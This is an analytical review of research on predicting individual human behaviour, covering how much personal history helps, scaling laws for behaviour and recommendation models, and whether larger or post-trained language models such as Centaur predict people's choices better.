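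A moderate number of trades is enough to reveal the general habits behind a final position, but a longer list is more likely to include the purchases relevant to the next trade. Written summaries also improved as they drew on more trades, but the raw list always gave better predictions of the next trade. Examples from other wallets helped about equally regardless of the list's length.

The clearest formula for history length comes from *PRISM* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on ranking items in a recommendation system. Most such systems represent an item in the same way for everyone who has seen it. PRISM instead stores a compact code for each past encounter, which combines the user's interests at that moment, the item's relation to them, and the other items competing for attention. The same cooking video can therefore have different codes for a casual viewer and a professional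 cook.

The researchers compared a ranking model with these codes to one without them. They measured normalised entropy, which is the model's loss divided by the loss from always predicting the average response rate.

| Past events retained | Reduction in normalised entropy |
|---|---|
| 26 | 0.06% |
| 76 | 0.10% |
| 135 | 0.13% |
| 240 | 0.17% |

A power law fits all four points closely:

g(L) = 0.0131 × L^0.468

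Here L is the number of events and g is the reduction in per cent. Doubling the number of events multiplies the reduction by 2^0.468, or about 1.38. Each of the last 105 events added about a sixth as much as each of the first 26.

These are tiny changes in loss rather than accuracy. They are small partly because the ranking model already had its usual information about each user, so they measure only what the codes add. On a service with billions of users, Wu and colleagues treat any reduction above 0.03% as a real improvement. The formula has no upper limit, so it can't hold for indefinitely longer histories. Extrapolated, it gives a 1% reduction at about 10,500 events, more than 40 times the longest history they tested.

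We can fit the same kind of curve to the two interview results from Park and colleagues. Using the whole interview instead of a fifth of it raised the advantage over demographics from 6.7 to 9.0 points, which gives an exponent of about 0.18. Doubling the interview would then multiply the advantage by only 1.14. A curve based on two points is very rough, and the two studies use different measures, but the contrast between them is plausible. A recommendation system has to predict reactions to a huge variety of items, and each past event may reveal another interest, whereas people telling their life story keep returning to the same job, family and beliefs.

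### When more history makes predictions worse

More information can make a real model less accurate, because models don't always filter out what doesn't help. An ideal predictor would ignore unhelpful information, so receiving more would never reduce its accuracy on average.

Some records are stale. Suppose a man drank coffee every morning for two years and switched to tea three weeks ago. A model that predicts his most frequent choice will keep predicting coffee for almost two more years, while a model that uses only the last two weeks of records will predict tea. Other records are irrelevant and can pull a prediction towards what the person did in a quite different situation. Records can also conflict because the log lacks the reasons for them. If a shopper buys heavy metal for herself and nursery rhymes for her nephew, her next album is hard to predict from a log that doesn't show who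 each one was for.

In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used six tasks in which a model imitates or predicts a particular user, such as guessing how many stars the user gave a product or writing a headline in the user's style. For each request, a search program found the most relevant records in the user's history, and the researchers varied how many of these the model received.

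Quality was highest when the model was given five relevant records from the person's history. With ten, it fell by 0.8 points on an index where the researchers' own method scores about 100. Five records made the result worse than giving the model no history on 23.2% of requests, and ten records did so on 31.7%.

Their solution is to look for a minimal sufficient profile, the cheapest selection of records that is nearly as useful as the best possible one. If U(S) is the usefulness of a selection S, c(S) is its cost in tokens and U* is the highest usefulness available, the aim is to

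minimise c(S) subject to U(S) ≥ U* – ε

where ε is the small loss of usefulness that we are willing to accept. The search covers at most 20 candidate records, but the order of the records also matters, so there are far too many possible selections to try them all. Liu, Qiu and colleagues tried a sample of them in advance on cases where they knew the user's real response. They scored each selection by how much more probable it made that response, with a bonus if the user's own records worked better than similar records from other people and a penalty for length. A small model then learned from these scores to add one record at a time and to decide when to stop. It may stop before adding any.

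This method beat all eight alternatives on every task. It used an average of 510 tokens of history per request, 43.6% fewer than the strongest alternative. When the researchers forced it to add one more record after its stopping point, the results improved in 18.0% of cases and got worse in 16.9%. When they forced it to add three more, the results improved in 9.9% of cases and got worse in 35.9%.

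However, a longer history can still help a little if the records are selected well. When Liu, Qiu and colleagues removed the penalty for length, the method chose profiles that were 45% longer, and quality rose slightly, from 99.9 to 100.2. Length itself may not explain the drop from five records to ten, because that system always added the next most relevant record, whether or not it was useful.

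Much of the benefit also didn't depend on the records being the user's own. When the researchers replaced them with closely matched records from other users, quality fell by less than one point. A model may learn from a past headline how headlines in general should look, which is useful but not specific to the user.

Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaFactor*, found something similar with descriptions of what users want from a response. They distilled 66,018 examples into 13 general factors, such as whether an explanation fits what the user already knows and whether it respects the user's practical constraints. They identified which factors mattered for a request by removing each one in turn and measuring how much less probable the model's earlier output became. Using only the factors that mattered worked better than using a fixed set, on all four benchmarks and with all four models.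 They aimed to produce well-tailored text, so the result is only indirect evidence about predicting what a person will do.

The trading data contain both kinds of failure. As histories grew very long, models became worse at estimating how strongly a wallet had committed to one side of a market. Yang and colleagues think this is because the written profile has to summarise varied behaviour in a few short fields. Using a profile from an unrelated wallet did more damage and led to very large errors in predicted trade sizes.

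### A different kind of record can be worth more than a longer one

A second kind of data may still add a lot after the returns from the first have flattened. Park and colleagues' interview twins gained 3.4 points when they also received the person's survey answers, and twins with both sources were the most accurate in every part of the survey. On the rough curve above, the same gain from interviews alone would take about 11 hours of conversation instead of two. The survey answers probably did better because they filled gaps in what people had talked about.

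The extra accuracy raised the cost of simulating all of one participant's answers from $0.72 with the interview alone to $1.91 with both sources, at list prices. Even the higher cost is small compared with the $60 that each participant received for the interview and the first round of questionnaires and games.

A short, relevant record can improve predictions more than a much longer, less relevant one. A fifth of an interview, about 1,300 words, put Park and colleagues' twins 6.7 points ahead of demographics on a survey about similar topics. Peng and colleagues' records were perhaps 15 to 20 times as long, but they hardly improved on demographics for unfamiliar topics, even allowing for the different scoring.

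How much data is enough therefore depends on the question. Half an hour of well-chosen questions may give most of the accuracy of a two-hour interview when predicting a stable trait, or opinions close to what the person has already discussed. Predicting the next action in a changing situation requires a recent, detailed record, and a longer record can keep improving the predictions. More of the same data will probably help very little with a question unlike anything in the record.

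### Beyond a few hours or a few hundred events

The curves cover only a small part of what many people's devices already store. Park and colleagues stopped at two hours of interview. The users in Di Cursi and colleagues' study had written 867 words on average, and *Less Is Personal* never gave a model more than 20 past records to choose from. PRISM kept at most 400 events from the past 30 days. Its longer histories only reached further back within that month, so its curve can't show whether much older records lose their value.

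Random deletion is similarly limited because it shows how much accuracy a model loses with less of the same conversation. This is a poor guide to how much it would gain from years of messages, purchases and locations. The gains might keep shrinking as the main facts repeat and old records become outdated. But a much longer record could also contain information that a short one almost never does, especially about rare events. For example, 20 years of messages may show how someone behaved in the month after each of two job losses, which a two-hour interview may not cover.

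## What is gained by training behaviour models on more users and with more parameters?

A person's history, however long, doesn't show how they would behave after losing a job if they have never lost one. Other people's histories can fill some of that gap, and the largest behaviour models train on trillions of recorded actions. Developers disagree about how much further growth helps. Researchers at one payment company found that gains flattened beyond about 30 million users, while several recommendation companies report continued gains at far larger sizes.

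### From logs to sequences

*BehaveGPT*, by Gong, Ding and colleagues (2025), describes a fairly simple behaviour model for logs from Honor phones. Each event records the day of the week, the time, the place and what happened. The model converts each of these into a list of numbers and joins the four lists. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then combines the last 90 events, giving more weight to those that help the prediction. The model outputs a probability for each of 39 kinds of behaviour, such as work or news. The finished model was correct about 47% of the time, compared with 42% for the best of ten other methods.

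LUMOS, which Nigam, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built for the Indian sports platform Dream11, works with days instead of single events. For each of the last 360 days, it receives 13 measures of the user's activity, 32 features of the sporting calendar and nine fixed facts about the user. Days without activity appear as zeros, so the model can also learn from inactivity. To predict the next seven days, it combines the schedule of upcoming matches with the most relevant days in the user's past. At the start of one cricket tournament, for example, it gave most weight to the last week or two and to big matches from the year before.

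### What the LUMOS curves imply

Nigam and colleagues had four years of records from 250 million users. They trained a model with 7.23 million parameters on varying amounts of data, from about 2.5 to 50 terabytes, and then compared models of four sizes. They fitted one law for data and one for parameters:

L(D) = 0.507 D^–0.048

L(N) = 0.438 N^–0.152

Doubling the data cuts the loss by 3.3% (a factor of 2^–0.048), while doubling the parameters cuts it by 10% (a factor of 2^–0.152). Halving the loss would take nearly 1.9 million times as much data or about 96 times as many parameters. Nigam and colleagues conclude that parameters matter more than data.

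However, the parameter law doesn't match the losses listed for the four models. The loss fell by 2.8%, from 0.3347 for the smallest model to 0.3254 for the largest (20.81 million parameters), whereas the law implies a fall of about 15%. A power law fitted to the four listed losses has an exponent of only about 0.027, which would make extra parameters less useful than extra data. The published exponent may come from other runs. That would also explain why the published fit is loose (R² = 0.622), although the four listed losses lie almost exactly on a smooth curve.

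Even a correct exponent wouldn't justify extrapolating so far. The largest model is less than three times the size of the smallest, and neither law has a term for irreducible error. A curve with such a term fits the four losses just as well. For example, 0.3005 + 0.062 N^–0.3, with N in millions, matches all four to within about 0.0002.

| Formula for the loss | Effect of doubling the smallest model | Parameters needed to halve its loss |
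|---|---|---|
| Published law | –10% | 96 times as many |
| Power law through the four listed losses | –1.8% | over 100 billion times as many |
| Curve with a floor, through the same losses | –1.9% | impossible at any size |

The two curves fitted to the listed losses predict similar losses after the next doubling but very different losses in the long run. If the loss really has a floor, no model could get more than about 10% below the smallest model's loss. Halving the loss also has no simple meaning, because the loss combines errors on 13 kinds of behaviour, with weights that change during training.

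Short extrapolations are more reliable than extrapolations to nearly two million times the data. *Predictable Scaling* (2026), from Meta, describes using small training runs to predict how proposed changes to a ranking model would perform at full size. The prediction errors were no larger than the differences between repeated runs of the same model, and the method saved 79% to 88% of the computing.

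### Balancing data and parameters

Gong and colleagues fitted a formula that does include a floor, L_0:

L(N,D) = C_N N^–0.51 + C_D D^–0.23 + L_0

Researchers trained three models, with 0.4 to 24 million parameters, on six amounts of data each. Their wider comparisons used up to 600 million records. Their scaling exponents imply that doubling the parameters removes 30% of the loss due to limited model size, and doubling the data removes 15% of the loss due to limited data. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage because it includes a minimum that neither change reduces.

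The larger exponent for parameters favours spending extra compute on data, because the penalty for a finite model shrinks so quickly that the shortage of data soon becomes the main problem. If training compute is proportional to N × D, the best use of it keeps the two penalties in a fixed ratio, so N^0.51 must grow as fast as D^0.23. N then grows as compute to the power 0.31, and D as compute to the power 0.69. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about twice the parameters and five times the data. Gong and colleagues also found that models too large for their data fitted the training records too closely and became much worse at predicting new ones.

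They put the best ratio at about five records per parameter and conclude that behaviour models don't need extremely large datasets. But they tried only one to ten records per parameter, so they could not have found a much higher ratio. Brüel Gabrielsson (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, searched more widely, with about 600 training runs on shopping logs. The best ratio fell from about 344 events per parameter at the smallest compute budget to 36 at a budget 10,000 times larger, so on these logs parameters should grow faster than data as budgets rise. The phone logs gave the opposite result.

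The number of different actions may explain part of the difference. Gong and colleagues' model chooses among 39 broad behaviours, whereas the shopping logs contain around 100 million distinct actions, many of which appear only once or twice. Learning about rare products probably takes far more data than learning when people tend to read the news. No single ratio of data to parameters yet applies to behaviour in general.

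### Where more users stopped helping

The strongest evidence for a plateau comes from Alipay, a Chinese payment service. In *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to condense each person's payment history into a list of numbers. During training, the list had to match a description of that person's later behaviour more closely than it matched descriptions of other people's later behaviour. They then froze the model and trained simple classifiers on the lists for uses such as marketing and risk control. They report results averaged over 50 test datasets of half a million users each.

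| What they increased | Range | What stayed the same | Where gains flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 to 100 million | 180 days of history, about 100 million parameters | about 30 million |
| History | 30 to 120 days | 100 million users | about 60 days |
| Parameters | 50 to 400 million | 100 million users, 180 days of history | about 200 million |

The model with 400 million parameters had a lower training loss than the one with 200 million, but the classifiers were hardly more accurate. Dou and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Payments follow routines, so after the first tens of millions of users, most new records resemble ones already in the data. Extra parameters then capture details of those routines that don't help the classifiers. The model trained on Dutch population registers levelled off much earlier, at about 100,000 people, though it was predicting only one outcome.

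Dou and colleagues tested their explanation by compressing the histories before training. Their method replaces a stretch of behaviour with the closest entry in a learned codebook, which captures broad habits, then uses further codebooks to add the detail that entry missed. Compression made little difference with few users or short histories. Beyond about 12 million users or 64 days, models trained on the codes did better than models trained on the raw records, and the gap widened with more data. A version that used fewer codes for routine periods raised the average AUC from 74.6% to 76.4%. The plateau therefore partly reflected how well the model could use raw records, and people may be more predictable than the plateau suggests.

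Each of Dou and colleagues' curves also had to level off eventually, because they changed one quantity at a time, which lowers only one part of the loss. At ByteDance, the owner of the Chinese video app Douyin, adding parameters helped more when the model was also trained on more data. *TokenMixer-Large* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 2.3-billion-parameter live-streaming model with the next smaller one. The larger model improved a per-user version of AUC by 0.41% with 30 days of training data and by 0.70% with 60 days. A test that stopped at 30 days would have missed much of the benefit of the extra parameters.

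### Recommendation models that kept improving

Older recommendation models also plateaued. Meta's used thousands of features, many designed by hand, and stopped improving at about 200 billion parameters. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) replaced these models with HSTU, which puts the items a person saw and the person's reactions into one long sequence. The HSTU models reached 1.5 trillion parameters. Nearly all of these must be entries in lookup tables that describe individual items, because the part that processes the sequence had at most 24 layers, each 1,024 numbers wide, and a network of that size has only a few hundred million parameters.

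Zhai and colleagues measured normalised entropy, the same relative measure of loss as in the PRISM study. It followed

NE = 0.549 – 0.0053 ln C

where C is the amount of computing used for training per day. Each tenfold increase in computing lowered normalised entropy by about 0.012, and the trend continued over a range of about a thousandfold. At small budgets, the older models could still do better, thanks to their hand-designed features.

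Later studies also found continued gains. In Brüel Gabrielsson's shopping data, four successive tenfold increases in the training budget raised the share of cases in which the model's top ten candidates included the user's next action from 45.3% to 54.4%, 59.4%, 64.9% and 67.3%. The last increase brought the smallest gain. The test was also fairly easy, because the model chose only among actions in the same batch of test data, not among all 100 million.

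At ByteDance, Jiang and colleagues compared models on shopping data from Douyin. With 501 million parameters, their design had an AUC 0.94% higher than a standard neural network of about the same size. With 7.6 billion, the advantage was 1.20%. Using 15 times the parameters therefore added 0.26 percentage points to the advantage. Out of 10,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the larger model ranked at most 26 more pairs correctly.

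Companies also run online experiments, but these often change more than the size of the model. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya, 2026) compares Netflix systems with 2 million and 1 billion parameters, not counting the layers that represent and score titles. Netflix ran the larger system alongside its live service for a week, without showing the output to users. The larger system scored 7% to 22% higher on mean reciprocal rank, an average in which each prediction scores 1 if the right title comes first in the list, a half if it comes second, and so on. But it had also learned to predict several future titles instead of only the next one. In a separate test with two-day-old predictions, that change alone raised scores by 22% to 28%.

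The clearest evidence that model size itself has commercial value comes from advertising at Kuaishou, another Chinese video app. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports online experiments with four sizes of the same model, all using the same breadth of search for candidates. As the model grew from 30 million to 320 million parameters, the revenue gain rose steadily from 2.13% to 4.43%.

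### Why the results differ

Some targets have more room for improvement than others. Xu and colleagues gave each type of prediction its own ceiling, P_0:

P(N) = P_0 – (N/N_0)^–a

Here P is the mean reciprocal rank, N is the number of parameters, and N_0 and a are fitted constants. For short-term viewing, the fitted ceiling on P was 0.604, and the largest models were already close to it. For long-term taste, the ceiling was only 0.311, but the models still had room to improve. For viewing driven by release times and general popularity, the ceiling was 1.075. P can't exceed 1, so this estimate is too high, but it suggests that such viewing is highly predictable. For all three types, curves with a ceiling fitted better than straight lines against the logarithm of model size. Zhai and colleagues used a straight line of this kind for the amount of computing.

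Fresh data can matter more than scale for some targets. When Netflix's predictions were a day old, the score for short-term viewing fell by 31%, compared with the bigger system's 11% advantage on the same task. The score for long-term taste changed by at most 4%, even over longer delays.

The quality of the data also matters. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) attributes the lack of predictable scaling in this field to flawed raw logs, and argues that even the most advanced designs would perform poorly with them. The Alipay results partly support this, since compressing the records delayed the plateau. But HSTU improved steadily on logs from a real service, so raw logs don't always prevent scaling.

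A design that scales well in one setting may do badly in another. When Gong and colleagues tested HSTU on the Honor phone logs, it was right only 25% of the time, the lowest score of all the methods. HSTU's advantage at Meta came with very large amounts of compute and a huge, changing catalogue of items. The Honor test, which used phone behaviour in 39 categories, had neither.

The choice of measure can change which training settings look best. To save computing, Brüel Gabrielsson trained models to distinguish the user's next action from a sample of alternatives, and the size of that sample varied between runs. At the smallest computing budget, the runs with the lowest loss tended to be the worst at putting the right action in the top ten, so a developer who looked only at loss would have chosen the wrong settings. At a budget a thousand times larger, the runs with the lowest loss were also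 the best on this measure.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a gain. Dou and colleagues report "almost no additional gain" from doubling a model's parameters. Jiang and colleagues consider a 0.26% improvement from 15 times as many parameters a success, although it would be hard to see on an accuracy chart like Alipay's. Both views are reasonable, because an improvement that makes no practical difference to a classifier may be worth a lot to an online shop.

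### Why a tiny improvement can be worth a lot

Zhai and colleagues consider a fall of 0.001 in normalised entropy significant because it generally improves the main business measures by about 0.5% on a service with billions of users. When they replaced their older ranking model, normalised entropy for the main type of engagement fell from 0.498 to 0.485, and engagement rose by 12.4%. ByteDance found a similar pattern, although its new models differed from the old ones in design as well as size.

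| Douyin service | Parameters, old and new | Gain in AUC | Business result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 1 billion, 7 billion | 0.35% | advertiser satisfaction up 2.0% |
| Shopping | 150 million, 4 billion | 0.51% | orders up 1.66% |
| Live streaming | 500 million, 2 billion | 0.7% (per-user version) | payments up 1.4% |

A recommendation system has to choose a few items from thousands of candidates, rather than predict everything a person will do. Many candidates have almost the same score, so a slightly better model can change which item comes first. Because people can respond only to what they see, business results depend on the effect of showing them different items as well as on how accurately the model predicts their behaviour.

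The other reason is the number of users. Suppose a billion people each respond to ten posts a day. A 0.5% increase in responses would bring the platform 50 million more a day, but each person would respond to only one extra post every 20 days on average.

Lowering normalised entropy by 0.001 adds very little to what the platform knows about any one person. If people respond to 10% of posts, always predicting that rate gives a log loss of 0.325. A normalised entropy of 0.485 then means a loss of 0.1577, so the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to what people actually did is 85.41%. Lowering normalised entropy to 0.484 raises that mean to 85.44%.

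## Do larger language models predict individuals better?

Developers build recommendation models to predict what users will do next, but they train language models mainly on text, and few developers aim to predict survey answers or choices in a laboratory. Such predictions might still improve as language models grow, because text contains a great deal about how people think and behave. So far, larger and newer models do predict people better, but most of the gain seems to come from a better grasp of questions, tasks and common answers, and little from better use of one person's record.

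### Three tests of scale

Ziems and colleagues evaluated 85 language models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, all with the same basic design and trained on the same collection of web text. Training each model took between 10^18 and 10^20 arithmetic operations. The same number of operations can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more text, so the researchers found the best combination for each number of operations and plotted the loss of those models on three tasks.

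| Data | What the model predicts | Level | Variation in loss explained by computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | the spread of answers in a demographic group | group | 85% |
| Psych-101 (psychology experiments) | a participant's next choice, given the earlier ones | individual | 97% |
| Americans' Changing Lives (panel survey) | a respondent's answer in 2019, given earlier answers | individual | 88% |

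Loss fell smoothly with computation on all three, although none of the models was trained specifically to predict people. The last column measures how closely the results follow a line, not how steeply the line falls.

Ziems and colleagues also tested 35 larger open models on the World Values Survey and compared each model's error with its scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. General ability explained 60% of the variation in error for Canada but only 6% for Pakistan and 8% for Myanmar. The link was strongest for the countries whose cities appeared most often in a sample of web text. This result is about predicting groups, but it probably applies to predicting individuals too, because a model with little data about a person relies on its guess about the group.

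For Myanmar, the researchers estimate that 83 times as much computation would bring the error close to zero. That calculation assumes each tenfold increase in computation removes a fixed amount of error. Under the general formula in the same paper, each tenfold increase removes a fixed percentage of the remaining error, and 83 times the computation would cut the error by only about two-thirds.

### From lower loss to more correct answers

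The 85 models were too weak to show how loss relates to accuracy, so for this step Ziems and colleagues used the 35 open models, which came from seven families and had up to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they fitted a straight line or an S-shaped curve that converts loss into accuracy. They could then calculate the loss required for a target accuracy, and the computation required to reach that loss.

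In one Psych-101 experiment, people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs, deciding when to stick with a good option and when to explore. The best model predicted 72% of the choices, with a loss of 0.7. Reaching 90% would require a loss of 0.2 and about 40 times as much computation. But people may explore partly at random. If that randomness alone produces a loss above 0.2, no amount of computation will be enough. The fitted line can't show whether this is the case because it includes no minimum loss.

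The outlook for the panel survey is much worse. The best model there, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time, with a loss of 0.9. To gain five more percentage points, the loss would have to fall by 0.36, which would take over 1,000 times as much computation. Ziems and colleagues project that accuracy could never exceed 77%.

The 77% figure matches what we get by extending the straight line to a loss of zero: 65 + 5 × (0.9/0.36) = 77.5. But a model with zero loss gives every true answer a probability of 1, so it would be right 100% of the time. The line must therefore bend somewhere, and the real limit on how predictable people are could be higher or lower than 77%.

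The projection also extends far beyond the controlled tests. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), training Yi 1.5 34B took about 7 × 10^23 operations, some 7,000 times the largest budget in those tests. A thousand times more compute would be seven million times that budget. Ziems and colleagues mention a scaling law that accurately predicted loss 300 times beyond its largest run, and they present their own projections as rough magnitudes. They also give no score for repeating each respondent's 2011 answer, so it's hard to tell how much of the 65% requires a language model.

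### Choices that do not follow the trend

Ziems and colleagues don't expect scale alone to improve predictions on at least a third of the psychology experiments. In one of these experiments, loss did not fall as computation increased. In seven others, loss predicted accuracy poorly. These seven are weaker evidence that scale won't help, because accuracy might still improve by an amount that loss doesn't predict.

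The experiments with the strongest trends were simple games of choice in which each option's payoff was stable and independent of the others. The researchers suggest several reasons why other experiments did worse:

- Payoffs were related, so that people could infer one option's value from another's, and models may infer such links differently.
- People had to learn a new task without forgetting an old one, which people and neural networks do in different ways.
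- Similar-looking tasks required different strategies.
- The participants were unlike the people who dominate web text. Some studies, for example, compared people with and without amnesia or schizophrenia.
- Individuals were idiosyncratic. Attitudes to risk vary from person to person, and even the same person's can change from one session to the next.

The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, but they did test whether the weak trends merely reflected a lack of relevant training. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101, then compared them on five experiments with weak trends and two with strong ones. Larger models were significantly better on both experiments with strong trends. Among the other five, size helped only in a study that linked exploration to people's patience about rewards. The weak trend in that study may have come from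 a mismatch between its participants and web text, since training on real participants' data restored the benefit of size. On the remaining four, larger models had no significant advantage even after training on the same experiments.

Individual idiosyncrasy is the main reason a larger model may not predict one person better. If someone's attitude to risk differs between Monday and Thursday, a larger model can't infer Thursday's attitude from Monday's choices. It would need some of Thursday's choices or a record of what changed in between.

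### Small models trained on people's choices

Psych-101 was originally the training set for Centaur, a language model that researchers made by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B (*Centaur*, 2024). The dataset contains 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each record is a written transcript of one person's session, and the model learned to predict every choice from what came before it.

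Centaur predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. The specialised models had an average loss of 0.56, and Centaur's was 0.13 lower. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 65% to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for the specialised models.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested whether Centaur's performance required 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned 14 models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on the same data. Like Centaur's developers, they left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, called an adapter. With higher-rank adapters, which add more parameters, much smaller models matched the researchers' own reproduction of Centaur on participants who were not in the training data.

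| Adapter rank | Smallest model that matched the 70-billion-parameter one |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8 billion parameters |
| 8 (Centaur's own rank) | 3 billion |
| 16 | 1.7 billion |
| 32 or more | 0.6 billion |

Fine-tuning lowered loss by an average of 0.188 across the eight models in Oh and Gobet's main analysis. Replacing a fine-tuned model of 0.6 billion parameters with one of 14 billion lowered loss by only 0.019. Adding participants had diminishing returns, with successive doublings of the training data lowering the largest model's loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008.

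Size mattered much more on 18 experiments that were not in the training data.

| | New people, familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss across the eight models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Typical probability given to the real choice | 58% to 60% | 36% to 45% |
| Improvement in loss from ten times the parameters (Qwen3) | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Improvement in loss from ten times the parameters (Llama 3) | 0.026 | 0.172 |

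In the main comparison on new experiments, the largest model in each family was clearly the best, and performance was still improving with size. The comparison stops at 14 billion parameters, so it doesn't directly measure how far a small model falls behind one with 70 billion. Fine-tuning usually didn't make up for smaller size on the new experiments. Only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat an ordinary Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, whereas all 14 did on familiar experiments.

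These results are compatible with the smooth trends that Ziems and colleagues found. Before fine-tuning, larger models did better on Psych-101 in both studies. Fine-tuning teaches a small model much of what a large one has already learned about how people behave in such experiments, so size helps most when nobody has collected data on the task.

Neither study can show whether a larger model would use a person's behaviour in one task to predict their choices in another. Each participant in Psych-101 appears in a single experiment, so a model's only information about someone comes from the same session as the choice it predicts. Oh and Gobet therefore call for datasets in which the same people complete many different experiments. They also want to vary the number of experiments in the training data, which may matter more than the number of participants.

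### Objections to Centaur

One objection is that Centaur might predict choices without using the task. People often repeat their choices, so a model could do well by continuing the earlier pattern. Xie and Zhu (2025) and Liu and Ding (2025), whose work Oh and Gobet discuss, reported that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the earlier choices. Each pair tested this on only four experiments.

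Oh and Gobet repeated the test on 27 experiments with their own models. They measured how much of a model's advantage over random guessing remained:

R = (ln k – L_reduced) / (ln k – L_full)

Here k is the number of options, ln k is the loss from guessing at random, and the two values of L are the model's losses with the reduced and the full transcript. R is 1 if the model predicts as well with the reduced transcript as with the full one, and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

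Without the instructions, R was 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", R fell to –0.12. With only a minimal instruction and the earlier choices, R was –0.26. The models therefore relied heavily on the details of the task.

A score below zero also shows how poorly the models handled the reduced transcripts, having trained only on full ones. A model trained from the start on earlier choices alone might well beat random guessing. The test is therefore good evidence of what these models use, but it doesn't reliably measure how much a model could learn from the earlier choices.

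A second test shuffled the order of earlier events. This hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in an experiment with independent questions, but it did change them in an experiment where each offer depended on the person's previous answer. A model that has learned when order matters should behave this way.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur's success is unsurprising and that predicting behaviour is different from explaining it. It also criticises the comparison with other models for leaving out those based on cognitive architectures (programs that specify the steps of a mental process). Oh and Gobet agree that models like Centaur explain nothing about how people choose. They suggest using these models to estimate how predictable behaviour is in a familiar experiment, so psychologists can see how much their theories miss. The lack of explanation matters little to someone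 who only wants accurate predictions, but the missing comparisons matter more because outperforming a limited set of models is weaker evidence that the predictions are good.

### Training a model as an assistant makes it less like people

Most people use language models that have had further training, called post-training, to follow instructions, reason step by step or process images. A base model is one that has not had post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained models with a larger dataset, Psych-201, which contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people.

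In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted people better than the same model after further training. On average, training to follow instructions worsened predictions by 0.11 standard deviations, training to reason by 0.14 and training to process images by 0.07. Predictions worsened most in experiments on language and reasoning. Base models learn from human text, which reflects people's habits and mistakes, whereas post-training rewards correct answers that many people would not give.

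The differences are small but have grown. For models trained to follow instructions, the gap was 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models kept improving over the same period. The best model overall was the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, partly because the newest Qwen generations have no public base model of that size.

Overconfidence can't fully explain the assistants' higher loss, because Binz and colleagues found that their accuracy suffered too. Overconfidence alone would raise an assistant's loss without changing its top guess. Further training doesn't have to make predictions worse. Centaur also had further training, and it predicted people better than its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments that were not in its training data.

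The researchers also added personal details to the transcripts, such as age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. The effect ranged from –0.02 standard deviations for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to 0.02 for one with 70 billion. Even in studies of how behaviour changes with age, these details hardly helped. One likely reason is that the transcript already contained the person's earlier choices in the same task, which are much more direct evidence of their next choice than nationality or a questionnaire score.

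### Changing the model and keeping the personal data

Giving two models the same people's records is the most direct way to test what a better model adds. Park and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, released in 2024, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The developers don't publish the models' sizes, so the newer model may not be the larger one.

| Information about the person | Survey accuracy, GPT-4o | Survey accuracy, Opus 5.5 | Personality correlation, GPT-4o | Personality correlation, Opus 5.5 |
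|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 56.2% | 60.4% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Self-written paragraph | 56.2% | 59.7% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 69.3% | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Interview | 65.6% | 69.4% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 72.8% | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than the older model on the General Social Survey, however much information it was given about the person. Its advantage was only 0.2 points larger with an interview and survey answers than with demographics, a difference that could be due to chance. If Opus 5.5 were much better at drawing conclusions from a personal record, its advantage should have been clearly larger with the more detailed record.

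Much of the improvement may come from more consistent answers. When the researchers ran the interview twins twice, GPT-4o gave the same survey answer 79% of the time and Opus 5.5 96% of the time. Random variation in either the model's answers or the person's own answers lowers the agreement between them. After the researchers corrected for both, the two models were indistinguishable on the survey. Someone with only GPT-4o might therefore get part of the improvement by asking each question several times and combining the answers.

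The newer model was no better at predicting choices in economic games, where its correlations were higher when it was given some kinds of record and lower when it was given others. Some distortions were also worse. Effects in the five published experiments were typically 5.2 times as large in the Opus 5.5 interview twins as in people, compared with 3.3 times for GPT-4o. When Opus 5.5 was given only demographics, its survey answers varied 70% as much as people's, compared with 94% for GPT-4o. A model can therefore become more accurate about individuals and still simulate a less realistic population than before.

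The two models had different prompts, and GPT-4o also received notes that it had written about each person from the viewpoint of several social sciences. Park and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on 50 participants, giving a series of OpenAI models the same interviews and the same prompt. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Opus 5.5 at about 70%. When asked again, the participants repeated 80% of their answers.

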